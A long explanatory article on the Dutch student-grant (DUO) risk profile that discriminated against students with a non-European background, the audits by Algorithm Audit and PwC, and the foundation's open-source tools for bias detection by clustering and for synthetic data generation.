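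Distance from the parental home would have been a hard case for the Rotterdam commission. It is plausibly linked to misuse, since a student has less reason to move out to an address near their parents, but it is also a strong proxy.

Manual selection made the bias much worse. Some of the increase would have happened even if officials had just followed the ranking, but the ranking can't easily explain all of it. In 2014 students with a non-European background made up 43.5% of the highest risk category but 73.9% of the high-risk students officials selected. In 2019 the profile as a whole no longer put them in the high-risk categories more often, largely because many students born outside Europe had parents whose address DUO didn't know. Officials still selected them 3.6 times as often.

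Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but its study did not cover how the bias arose at this stage. A plausible explanation is the instructions, under which officials paid extra attention to students who lived with relatives or in crowded homes and skipped student houses. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a parallel study for the education ministry, cites research showing that students without a migration background are overrepresented in student houses, where residents usually choose their new housemates. DUO had a practical reason to skip these houses, because checks on 366 residents in Groningen in 2013 had found little misuse and were legally awkward. But skipping them left more visits for everyone else. Officials could also see every student's name, so unconscious prejudice remains possible.

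### Why nobody knows the true rates

Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found no misuse. This figure compares all recipients in each group, including the great majority who never had a visit, so it does not mean that visits to students with a non-European background found no misuse more often.

According to the addendum's totals for 2014, about 60% of the visits to these students led to a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of the visits to all other students. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in this group mostly to excessive checking. Excessive checking explains why the group received 63% of the visits although it made up only 22% of the recipients, but it does not explain why the group had 86% of the findings of misuse.

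One possible explanation is that misuse was more common in this group. Another is that officials selected different kinds of cases in each group, for example only the most suspicious in one and a more mixed set in the other. The visits themselves may also have been biased. PwC found DUO minutes from 2013 that mention a certain prejudice in the contractors' reports. The addendum could not test the visits for bias, and the random samples, with 25 cases of misuse between them, were too small to give a reliable rate for each group. Algorithm Audit is therefore right to conclude that the true rates are unknown, but its use of "mostly" goes further than the data support.

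Even a real difference in misuse would not have justified the process on its own, because DUO would still have had to show that its criteria were suitable and necessary.

The same caution applies to the figures on objections. In the four years examined, between 79% and 85% of the students who objected to a finding of misuse had a non-European background, which broadly fits what the lawyers had told the journalists. DUO upheld objections equally often for every group, so the addendum found no bias in the procedure. But if DUO had wrongly accused one group more often, a good procedure should have upheld a larger share of that group's objections, so equal rates are reassuring only if the original decisions were equally sound. The procedure was also unlikely to reveal a biased profile. Students had to object in writing on paper, and PwC reports that the way DUO selected people came up in only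 two cases in eleven years.

### Apology, verdict and compensation

PwC had finished its study in January 2024, before the data on origin were available. It used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood, which Algorithm Audit had declined to do. It then applied the 80% rule, an American rule of thumb under which a selection is suspect if one group's chance of being selected is less than 80% of the other's. The officials' desk review failed this test because students from neighbourhoods with many migrants were much more likely to go on to a visit. Over the whole period, 69% of the students selected for further investigation turned out not to have misused the grant. PwC said bias in the selection was likely but did not rule on its legality.

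Neighbourhood data revealed the problem but could not measure it accurately. Using these data, PwC found no disproportionate chance of losing the grant after a visit, whereas the data on students' own origins show a large gap at that stage. Algorithm Audit was right that the method was crude, but without it the government would have had no statistical evidence about migration background in March 2024.

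PwC also examined more of the history, reading about 3,500 documents and holding 52 interviews, while the foundation worked from some 125 documents and two workshops with DUO staff. Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO or the ministry had been aware of a risk of unequal treatment, but PwC found papers from February 2010 showing that those involved knew the selection mostly picked out vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch. A handover document from June 2010 noted that misuse was more common among minority groups, but the passage was missing from a later version that month.

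This bears on the foundation's independence. It published findings that hurt a paying client, and the addendum's figures are far more damaging than PwC's. But it depended on what DUO gave it, as it openly warned, and its conclusion about who knew what was milder than the documents supported.

On 1 March 2024 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination. The foundation's first report went to parliament the same day, but it contained no measurements of origin, so the statistical evidence behind the apology came from PwC's study. The addendum provided direct measurements two months later. In November 2024 the Data Protection Authority concluded that DUO's method was discriminatory and therefore unlawful, a legal judgement that neither study had made. The government then announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

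Amnesty International also called the system discriminatory in its 2024 report on the case, *Profiled Without Protection*, and criticised the state for failing to protect students from it. Algorithm Audit told DUO to justify the profile properly before using it again, to stop using one criterion at several stages and to set rules for its algorithms. It also suggested hiding students' names from officials. These recommendations would still allow DUO to use a better profile, whereas by 2026 Amnesty had come to reject risk profiling in social security altogether.

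The 2014 results on distance suggest that a profile can direct checks towards real misuse among students in higher education, who have been eligible for the grant again since 2023. DUO has no such evidence for vocational students, so random checks are easier to defend for them until a larger sample provides some.

### Whether the profile was AI

Algorithm Audit states that DUO used neither a self-learning algorithm nor artificial intelligence. The profile was a fixed table and a multiplication, which officials could have done by hand. It was still an algorithm by the Dutch government's definition. The EU's AI Act came too late to apply to it, but DUO or another agency could still build a similar profile.

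Hand-written rules fall outside the Act, so it matters how DUO made its rules. In 2010 staff chose the criteria from experience and what they called common sense, partly by searching lists of students for patterns. It is less clear whether people or a program set the weights, which came from an analysis of data on 934 students. If staff looked at the percentages and chose the weights themselves, people wrote the rules. If a program calculated the weights, a machine inferred part of the profile from data. The profile could then fall under the Act even though it never changed afterwards, because the Act doesn't require a system to keep learning once it is in use.

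Nobody can now check which of these happened, because the records do not explain how DUO selected the 934 students and the surviving spreadsheet has lost some of its formulas. The profile would probably fall outside the Act because people decided so much of it, but being confident of this would require documentation that DUO no longer has.

If the Act did cover such a profile, the duty to examine data for bias could have exposed the proxies. The duty of human oversight would have helped less, because the people who reviewed the scores at DUO made the bias worse. PwC advised DUO to design any new process in line with the Act, which DUO can do whether or not its next profile legally counts as AI.

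## Open-source tools: finding bias by clustering, and synthetic data

Algorithm Audit could measure the bias at DUO only because Statistics Netherlands had data on where students and their parents were born. Most auditors don't get such data. A car-sharing company, for example, doesn't know its drivers' ethnic origin. The foundation has therefore built a program that looks for groups with unusual outcomes without using anyone's ethnicity. It also offers a program that generates synthetic data, which are artificial records that together have similar statistics to a real dataset but don't copy the individuals in it.

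### Choosing what to compare

An auditor first has to choose a bias metric, the number to compare between groups. For DUO, the foundation chose the share of students whom the risk profile labelled high risk. The profile satisfies demographic parity if every demographic group has the same probability of getting that label. For example, if it labels 20% of students of Dutch origin high risk, it must also label 20% of students with a non-European background high risk.

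Unlike demographic parity, the false positive rate depends on whether the labels are correct. Here it is the share of honest students who get a high-risk label, so an auditor has to know who was honest to calculate it. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) had risk labels for almost 300,000 students but outcomes for only 3,179. Those 3,179 weren't representative because officials had picked them for a check.

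### Splitting a dataset into groups

The program uses Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering (HBAC). Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya published the method in 2021 to find users whom recommendation systems serve badly. It works as follows:

1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one whose bias metric has the highest standard deviation.
3. Split that cluster in two, putting people with similar characteristics together.
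4. Keep the split if both halves are large enough. Otherwise leave the cluster whole.
5. Repeat until no untried cluster is left or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

The standard deviation measures how much the metric varies within a cluster. For a yes-or-no metric it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people with the label. It is 0.5 if half the cluster is labelled high risk, 0.3 if 10% is, and zero if everyone or no one is. The program therefore picks the most mixed cluster next.

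The split uses k-means for numbers such as income. The program places two centres among the records, assigns each person to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its people, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Categories such as type of education have no average, so the foundation added k-modes, which uses the most common category as the centre and counts mismatches. K-modes treats all mismatches alike, so it counts a student who lives 1 to 2 km from home as equally different from one who lives 2 to 5 km away and one who lives 100 km away.

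The City of Amsterdam had already adapted HBAC to classification algorithms. It compared three ways of splitting clusters and found the largest bias with k-means in three of four datasets, though it called this result preliminary. Amsterdam added the algorithm's errors to the data as a heavily weighted column so that clusters would form around them. The foundation's version splits people by their characteristics alone and uses the metric only to decide which cluster to split next. This prevents clusters whose members share only errors, but the program can miss a disparity between people who otherwise look alike.

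The minimum cluster size also limits what the program can find. For DUO's 2014 data, Holstege and colleagues tried minimums from 5,000 to 30,000 students and chose the one that gave the best-separated clusters. Even at the lowest minimum, a badly treated group of 2,000 students could not have formed its own cluster.

### Telling bias from chance

HBAC produces clusters even from data without bias, and one of them will always deviate most from the rest. Testing that cluster on the data that produced it leads to false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times. About eleven of them will get nine or more heads, and a test on those tosses alone would suggest that their coins are loaded. If the eleven toss again, they will average about five heads.

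The remedy is sample splitting. The program forms the clusters with one part of the data, assigns the remaining people to the cluster with the nearest centre, and uses only those people to test for differences between clusters. The original method had neither a rule for assigning new people nor a detailed significance test, so the foundation added both. In 1,000 simulations without bias, Holstege and colleagues found substantial differences between clusters in the data used to form them, but these disappeared in the held-back data.

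Testing several clusters also increases the risk of a false alarm. When there is no bias, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten uses a 0.5% level and the overall risk falls back to just under 5%. The correction also works when the tests are related, as they are when each cluster is compared with all the others. Both precautions make the program more likely to miss real differences.

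When the metric is a model's prediction, a significant difference can also come from chance patterns in the data the model learned from. In another simulation, everyone had the same 50% chance of the true outcome, yet the model's predictions differed between clusters, and these differences were often significant in an ordinary test. For users who want to discount such differences, Holstege and colleagues suggest a permutation test, which shuffles the true outcomes many times to see how large the differences become by chance. But an inspector's visit burdens a student just as much if noise produced the label, so the ordinary test is better for finding out whom a profile burdens.

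### The second audit of DUO

Holstege and colleagues tried the program on DUO's risk profile and published the results at IASEAI'26, the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They left out the 34,050 recipients in 2014 whom the profile had not scored. They used 80% of the remaining 214,599 students to form the clusters and 20% to test them.

| Students | Typical members | Labelled high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
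|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | At research universities, living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | Mostly at universities of applied sciences | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | Mostly in vocational education, living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

All three clusters differed from the rest by a statistically significant amount, but with so many students even a trivial difference is significant. In the test data, 18.9% of the middle cluster was labelled high risk, compared with 20.8% of everyone else. A replication with the 2019 data produced two clusters, with 17% and 46% labelled high risk. An estimated 14% and 36% of the students in these clusters, respectively, had a non-European background.

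The differences in risk labels were to be expected, because the program grouped students by education, age and distance, the same three characteristics DUO's profile used to calculate the score. They could be seen in DUO's table without any clustering. A 19-year-old at the lowest vocational levels who lived within a kilometre of home scored 114 points, while a 19-year-old at a research university who lived more than 50 km away scored 16.

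Clustering helps more when a model is too complicated to read, like Rotterdam's, with its 500 decision trees, or when people make the decision, as DUO's officials did. Using the officials' selections as the metric would have been a harder and more useful test of the program.

The match with migration background is better evidence, because the program had no data on origin. The three characteristics form 160 combinations, each entirely within one cluster, so Holstege and colleagues could combine the group figures from Statistics Netherlands. The estimated shares are therefore probably close to the truth. But the group figures aren't enough to tell whether, within a cluster, students with a non-European background got the high-risk label more often than other students.

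A cluster is also a poor substitute for a demographic group. Most students in the high-risk cluster did not have a non-European background, and by these estimates the cluster contained only about 35% of the students with such a background. Without the figures on origin, an auditor would have seen a group of vocational students living near their parents and would have had to think of a link with ethnicity unaided. Someone who knows Dutch education might well do so, but auditors can't rely on a program to point them to it.

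The 2019 result depends heavily on the omission of 11,257 of that year's 50,233 students, to whom DUO's profile had given no score. The foundation's earlier audit had included them and found no bias in the profile's labels against students with a non-European background. The clusters suggest a bias among the students with a score, which is a legitimate concern, but an auditor who had only the clusters could easily have thought it applied to all recipients.

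The study is also not an independent test. All seven researchers either worked at the foundation or had worked there under a contract paid for by the SIDN Fund, and they already knew that the profile was biased. A more convincing trial would include real systems without bias and use analysts who didn't know which systems were biased. Holstege and colleagues say the program cannot establish prohibited discrimination on its own and should serve as the starting point for expert assessment.

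### From a cluster to a judgement

*Detecting higher-dimensional forms of proxy bias*, Algorithm Audit's documentation for the software, calls this combination of clustering and expert advice the Joint Fairness Assessment Method. Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge 2023 Finalists* (2023) lists the method. The foundation demonstrated it on a disinformation classifier based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The foundation trained the classifier itself on Twitter1516, a research dataset of true and false posts, rather than testing one that a platform was using.

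The OECD's *Higher-dimensional bias in a BERT-based disinformation classifier* (2024) reports that, in one cluster of 249 items, the classifier labelled true posts as false 8 percentage points more often. These posts tended to come from verified accounts with many followers. In a cluster of 46 items, mostly from unverified accounts with few followers, the classifier labelled false posts as true 13 percentage points more often.

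These differences amount to at most about 20 posts in the larger cluster and six in the smaller one. According to PyPI's *An expert-led, deliberative audit informed by a quantitative bias scan*, an early description of the method, the foundation repeated the analysis with 162 settings and reached the same findings. This makes it less likely that the findings resulted from a lucky choice of settings. Repeating the analysis doesn't replace a test on new posts, because a chance pattern in a dataset can persist under many settings.

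The foundation put four questions to a commission of four academics and two civil society organisations that work on disinformation. Did the characteristics of these clusters point to a protected ground? Was labelling a true post false as harmful as missing a false one? Could the gaps of 8 and 13 points be justified? Was it acceptable for the classifier to be harsher on prominent users than on obscure ones?

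The commission saw a low risk of discrimination by proxy, but noted that a verified profile or a large following could stand in for socio-economic status. Most members considered it worse to label a true post false than to miss a false one, because a wrong label restricts the author's freedom of expression. But where human moderators review flagged posts, the commission recommended focusing on the false posts the classifier misses. This makes sense because a moderator can correct a wrong flag but never sees a post the classifier let through.

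The commission concluded that the differences could be justified under certain conditions. Prominent users can spread disinformation further, which is a reason to check them more closely. But the commission warned against treating journalists unfairly. It would have been more concerned if the classifier had favoured prominent users. It asked for limits on error rates, continued monitoring, clear explanations and a way for users to appeal.

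The program could not have weighed free speech against the spread of disinformation, so the case shows why the foundation wants a commission. It is less useful as evidence about bias in moderation, because the model was old and the clusters were small. The data also described only accounts and posts, so nobody could check how the classifier treated people of different origins.

### Making artificial records

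When an auditor can't see the real records, for instance because they contain medical details or suspicions of fraud, the owner can provide synthetic data instead. Algorithm Audit's free program *python-synthpop* generates such data and is based on an existing package for the statistical language R. Its main method is CART (classification and regression trees).

Pater (2025), in *Practical Synthetic Data Generation*, a talk by a specialist at the Dutch education ministry, explains how CART fills in a table column by column. The program might first give each artificial person a sex, in the same proportions as in the real data. It then draws an age that fits the sex, and a level of education that fits both:

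P(sex, age, education) = P(sex) × P(age | sex) × P(education | sex, age)

The vertical bar means "given". For each column after the first, the program builds a decision tree from the real data. To fill in life satisfaction for a healthy 56-year-old man, it follows the tree's questions about health, age and sex to a group of similar real people, then picks one of their answers at random.

The package also offers a Gaussian copula, which preserves the distribution of each column and describes the link between any two columns with a single correlation. This method is simpler but can miss curved relationships. In DUO's 2014 data, for example, both the youngest and the oldest students were overrepresented in the high-risk cluster, and a single correlation would largely hide that pattern.

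The package checks whether the artificial data resemble the real data, whether they are useful for making predictions, and whether they disclose anything about real people. Its example, based on a Polish survey, generates only 100 artificial people, so the results are weak evidence of how well the program performs at full size. A good score can also hide a problem. Marital status scores 97% for similarity even though a third of its categories are missing, because hardly anyone is in those categories. Predictions of income are worse than guessing the average for everyone. One artificial woman has an income of −8, which is the survey's code for a missing answer. Pater warns that users need to know their data to get good results from CART.

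The example also gets a perfect privacy score. But it uses a threshold of zero, which suggests that at most an exact copy of a real record would have counted as a leak. Exact copies were hardly possible because the program generated ages such as 30.377064.

Pater describes a more informative check, which compares each artificial record's distance from the nearest real one with the distances between real records. If the artificial records are unusually close to the real ones, the program may have copied real people's data. Pater's team first relied on one privacy measure with a fixed threshold, but found that it was hard to interpret and did not account for context. Before generating anything, the team now also considers how sensitive the data are and how publication could affect the people in them.

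Synthetic data can leak information about real people even if it contains no copied records. Pilgram and El Emam (2025), in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*, name two such risks as critical. An outsider might work out that a particular person was in the original data, which is damaging if the data cover fraud suspects, or might infer a sensitive fact, for example because all the artificial women over 60 in a small village have the same illness. Pater regards synthetic data as outside European privacy law because the individuals are fake. Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC, is more cautious and warns in its *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* that re-identification may still be possible. The cautious view is safer, because artificial individuals can still reveal facts about real ones.

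In the package's example, every final group in a tree must contain at least five real people. A higher minimum makes it harder to trace an answer to one person, but it also merges small groups with their neighbours. In DUO's 2014 random sample, much of the evidence for distance as a criterion came from a handful of students living very close to home. Merging them with students who lived further away would have weakened the pattern.

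The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* found that synthetic datasets tend to hide disparities, so audits that use them underestimate bias. If an auditor runs HBAC on synthetic data and finds no bias, that is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. Synthetic data also can't supply information on ethnicity that the original data lacked. The Oxford finding could help an organisation show that it needs real sensitive data, because the AI Act allows the use of such data for bias detection only where synthetic or other data would not be enough.

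Synthetic data are more useful for preparing an audit. An auditor can learn how the tables fit together, write the analysis and correct its mistakes without seeing anyone's file. The data's owner can then run the analysis on the real data and return only totals, much as Statistics Netherlands did for DUO. Outside experts can also inspect the code and test it on the synthetic data.

### Use by others

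Both programs are free, and Algorithm Audit has built a web version that runs entirely in the user's browser, so an organisation doesn't have to send its data anywhere. In the bias detection program, low values of the metric must stand for the bad outcome, so "selected for examination" has to be coded as 0. Someone who codes it as 1 will mistake the most favoured group for the most disadvantaged one.

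There is little evidence of use by other organisations. More than 20 journalists, researchers and organisations have endorsed the foundation's joint method, but that doesn't mean they have used it. The Association of Netherlands Municipalities (VNG) lists the program in its AI guidance, under *Bias detectie tool Algorithm Audit*. The OECD's international catalogue also lists it, under *Unsupervised bias detection tool*, with a disclaimer that the OECD doesn't vet or endorse the tools listed. The entry's only use case is the foundation's own work on the BERT classifier.
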